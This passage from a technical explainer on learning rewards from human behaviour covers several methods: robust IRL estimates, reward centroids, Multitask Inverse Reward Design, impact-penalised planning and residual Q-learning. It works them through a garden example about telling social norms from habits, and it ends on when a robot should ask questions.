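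Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the simpler problem of estimating how much someone prefers one policy to another. In their test, a simulated person called Alice valued three kinds of object on a road, and the learner had six pieces of feedback from her, including a demonstration and some comparisons. It had to estimate how much more she liked always steering right than always steering left. The true answer was 0.39, but the rewards compatible with her feedback gave answers from −0.62 to 1.02. That range includes zero, so the feedback didn't show which policy she preferred. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. Using an arbitrary one of those rewards could have given an error of up to 1.64.

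More demonstrators can shrink the set of candidates, even if none of them is very good. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set a limit on how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible behaviour, and keep only the rewards consistent with every limit. They tested this on a grid with 20 hidden short cuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. The error, measured as how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the learned reward, dropped from 0.389 with 1 demonstrator to 0.043 with 20, while maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved (0.564 to 0.550).

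The limits also let the learner recognise habits that reduce people's reward only slightly. Suppose the limit is 0.5 units per walk. A reward that gives nothing for tapping stays in the set, because people who tap anyway lose only 0.1. A reward with no norm about the grass drops out, because people who take the path 88% of the time would be losing 1.76 per walk. However, the learner would still mistake a habit for something people wanted if it reduced their reward by more than 0.5.

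The limits have to be realistic for each demonstrator. If the visitors who don't know about the grass also get a limit of 0.5, the only values of the norm that fit both groups are between about 1.4 and 2.6, which excludes the regular walkers' true value of 4. Raising the visitors' limit to 2 would bring 4 back into the range.

### Acting on the average

Guarding against the worst case can make a robot too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, instead choose the policy with the smallest average loss over the compatible rewards. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so this is equivalent to planning with the average reward, which they call the *centroid*.

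The average depends on how much weight each candidate gets. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 seems neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that it can favour some policies over others before the learner has seen any recordings. They choose weights that avoid this in the demonstrator's own environment. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, and provided that the recordings cover every state, the centroid is then simply

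log π(a | s)

apart from its scale and an added constant. This is the same reward that came from setting V to zero everywhere. In the garden, it favours the path over the lawn by 2.0 and tapping over not tapping by 2.9, so averaging doesn't weaken the habit at all.

Averaging can't help here because every candidate in the set explains the taps by a reward for tapping. The candidates differ in their potential shaping, but none treats the tap as a habit. An observer who thinks it might be a habit has to add that possibility and give it a probability. If that probability is 90%, the average reward for a tap falls from 2.9 to 0.29.

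Lazzati and Metelli tested their centroids on a 10-by-10 grid, then reversed the controls so that "left" moved the agent right. The agent tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the squares where the demonstrator had taken them. They show this with maps of a few policies and give no success rates.

### When a written reward and a learned reward disagree

A designer may write one reward and learn another from behaviour, and the two may conflict. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine that Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness. If each source gives high probability to only a few rewards and one source is wrong, multiplying their probabilities by Bayes' rule gives a meaningless answer, because hardly any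 reward fits both.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds on *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which treats a written reward as evidence only about the environments its designer had in mind. MIRD works as follows:

1. Draw a number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trips, of which a share b follow the first reward and the rest follow the second.
3. Use IRL to find a single reward that would produce this mixture of trips.

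Repeating these steps gives a range of rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal agent following any of them does at least as well, by the true reward, as it would following the worse of the two original rewards. This guarantee is weak if both original rewards are bad.

In the garden example, MIRD cannot separate the norm from the habit. Suppose the written reward favours crossing the lawn without tapping, and the learned reward favours going round and tapping. In any mixture of those two trips, the share of taps equals the share of walks round, so MIRD never proposes going round *without* tapping, even though we want that trip if the tap is only a habit. A variant called MIRD-IF can propose it because it takes the weight for each feature from either reward. But MIRD-IF can also propose crossing the lawn and tapping, which may be worse than both original trips, so the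 guarantee no longer holds.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues combined these methods with a cautious planner adapted from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. The planner gives each action the score

Q(s, a) − λ × Impact(s, a)

where Impact is the average amount, over the candidate rewards, by which the action lowers what the agent can still achieve compared with doing nothing. The agent can start on a plan and stop just before a step it might regret.

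The test used a simulated kitchen, where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. When one reward favoured cake and the other toast, the robot should have made dough and stopped. Adding the two rewards always led it to make toast, because the toast reward was larger. MIRD and MIRD-IF made this mistake least often, but sometimes did nothing. When both rewards also gave a small amount for pasta, MIRD still made dough, while MIRD-IF kept the flour in case people wanted pasta.

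Another test combined a written reward of 1 for cake with a learned reward of about 0.1. RLSP, the method from the vase experiment, had inferred the learned reward from a cake already in the kitchen. The robot baked another cake under every method except one, which treated the two rewards as noisy measurements of the true reward. That method estimated the value of cake at about 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.71. This left a 22% chance that cake had negative value, so the robot didn't bake another, even though both rewards were positive.

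In the garden, a robot waiting at the gate can still take either route. A robot with a large enough λ would therefore wait there until someone gave it more information.

### Adding a new task to a copied policy

Another approach avoids inferring the demonstrator's reward. In *Residual Q-Learning*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2023) start with a policy π that imitates people and a new reward, r_new. They want the policy that is best for the people's unknown reward plus r_new.

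Let Q_R be the difference that the new reward makes to the value of each action. If the old and new policies have the same temperature and the two rewards have equal weight, the method repeatedly updates

Q_R(s, a) = r_new(s, a) + γE[τ log Σ_b π(b | s') exp(Q_R(s', b)/τ)]

and then chooses actions by

π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp(Q_R(s, a)/τ)

The demonstrator's reward and its value V don't appear. V enters the calculation twice, with opposite signs, and cancels, much as potential shaping does.

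The second formula is the same as the one for a default policy, except that everything people did replaces habit. Li and colleagues show that the method is equivalent to maximising r_new plus a multiple of log π. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use this in *Residual Policy Gradient* to interpret a common kind of fine-tuning, which trains a policy on a new reward while penalising it for moving away from the old policy.

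Because log π covers everything people did, the robot also keeps their habits and their old task. Suppose crossing the lawn gains 3 on the robot's next errand, and the temperature is 1. A person with a norm worth 4 against crossing would take the path 73% of the time. In the recordings, crossing gained 2 on the old errand, so the log-odds favour the path by 4 − 2 = 2. The robot subtracts the new gain from this, which leaves 2 − 3 = −1, so it counts both gains and takes the path only 27% of the time. It also keeps the habit of tapping the post, which it does 95% of the time, as people do.

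An observer who knows the old task reward can correct part of this by setting r_new to the new task reward minus the old one. Crossing then gains only 1 more than before, so the log-odds of taking the path are 2 − 1 = 1 and the robot takes it 73% of the time, though it still taps the post. Nobody has to work out the norm, but the correction requires the right temperature, which Li and colleagues avoid estimating by tuning the weight on log π.

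Li and colleagues wanted to adapt an existing policy while preserving its original task. The demonstrators were trained agents, and the new reward contained the requirements that resembled norms.

| Test | Starting policy | Completed the old task, before and after | Met the new requirement, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking without touching the lines | Trained on the task reward | 99.1%, 98.7% | 57.6%, 96.1% |
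| Parking without touching the lines | Imitation | 70.9%, 83.6% | 11.3%, 66.1% |
| Motorway driving in the right-hand lane | Imitation | 96.0%, 93.0% | 0.50, 0.99 (1 means always in that lane) |

The new requirement improved the imitating car's parking, probably because avoiding the lines helped guide it into the space. But that car still did much worse than the one that started from a better policy. The method relies on π being accurate wherever the new policy goes, and a robot on its way to the shed may soon leave the routes people recorded.

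Li and colleagues also tried training directly on r_new plus the multiple of log π. This is equivalent in theory, but a standard algorithm failed to learn to park that way. A later version, *Residual-MPPI* (2024), adapts a policy while it is running. On three simulated robots it did about as well as residual Q-learning. It used 2,000 steps of data to learn how the robot moved, while residual Q-learning used 4 million steps of training.

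### Which question is worth asking?

A question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the robot does. For the lawn, the useful question is "Would anyone mind if I cut across?" If crossing would do 20 units of harm and p is 50%, the robot will go round unless it asks. A truthful "no" would save it 2 units by letting it cross, and there is a 50% chance of that answer, so the expected benefit of asking is 1 unit. If interrupting the person does 0.5 units of harm, the robot should ask.

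The question is worth the most, 1.8, when p is 10% and the two routes are equally good. When p is lower, the robot will cross unless someone stops it, so the question is worth 18p, which is the chance of a norm (p) times the net loss that asking would prevent (18).

Asking "Would anyone mind if I didn't tap the post?" is worth much less. With a 3.2% chance of a norm, a truthful answer saves just under 0.1 per errand, so the question is worth an interruption only if the robot expects to run at least six errands.

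The answer also has to be reliable. If a neighbour who is right 90% of the time says that nobody minds people crossing the grass, the chance of a norm falls from 50% to 10%. That is exactly the threshold, so the robot gains nothing by crossing. It would do better to ask the owner. Asking a regular walker which way to go wouldn't help either, since people may answer out of habit.

Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case error can show when the feedback is too limited to act on, but an agent doesn't always need to ask a question when the candidates vary widely. If they all put the total penalty for crossing between 3 and 8, the agent should reject a short cut that saves 2, whichever candidate is right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give an example where asking helps. An assistant can book Alice a nine-hour flight for $1, a one-hour flight for $9, or one of two in between. She has asked for the shortest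 flight but usually picks cheap ones, and each of the four is best under some plausible trade-off between price and time, so the assistant should check before booking. They also point out that a household robot shouldn't have to learn how people want their walls painted before it bakes a cake. They did not test any rule for choosing questions.

A robot can also act and let people correct it. *MEReQ* (2024) infers what is missing from a policy's reward from the moments when a person steps in, then applies residual Q-learning. This approach could suit tapping the gatepost, though people who tap out of habit may not bother to correct a robot that doesn't. At a 3.2% chance of a norm, leaving out one tap has an expected loss only 0.03 higher than tapping. But at a 50% chance, crossing the lawn to see whether anyone objects has an expected loss 8 higher than going round, because the owner's objection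 would come only after the robot was on the grass.
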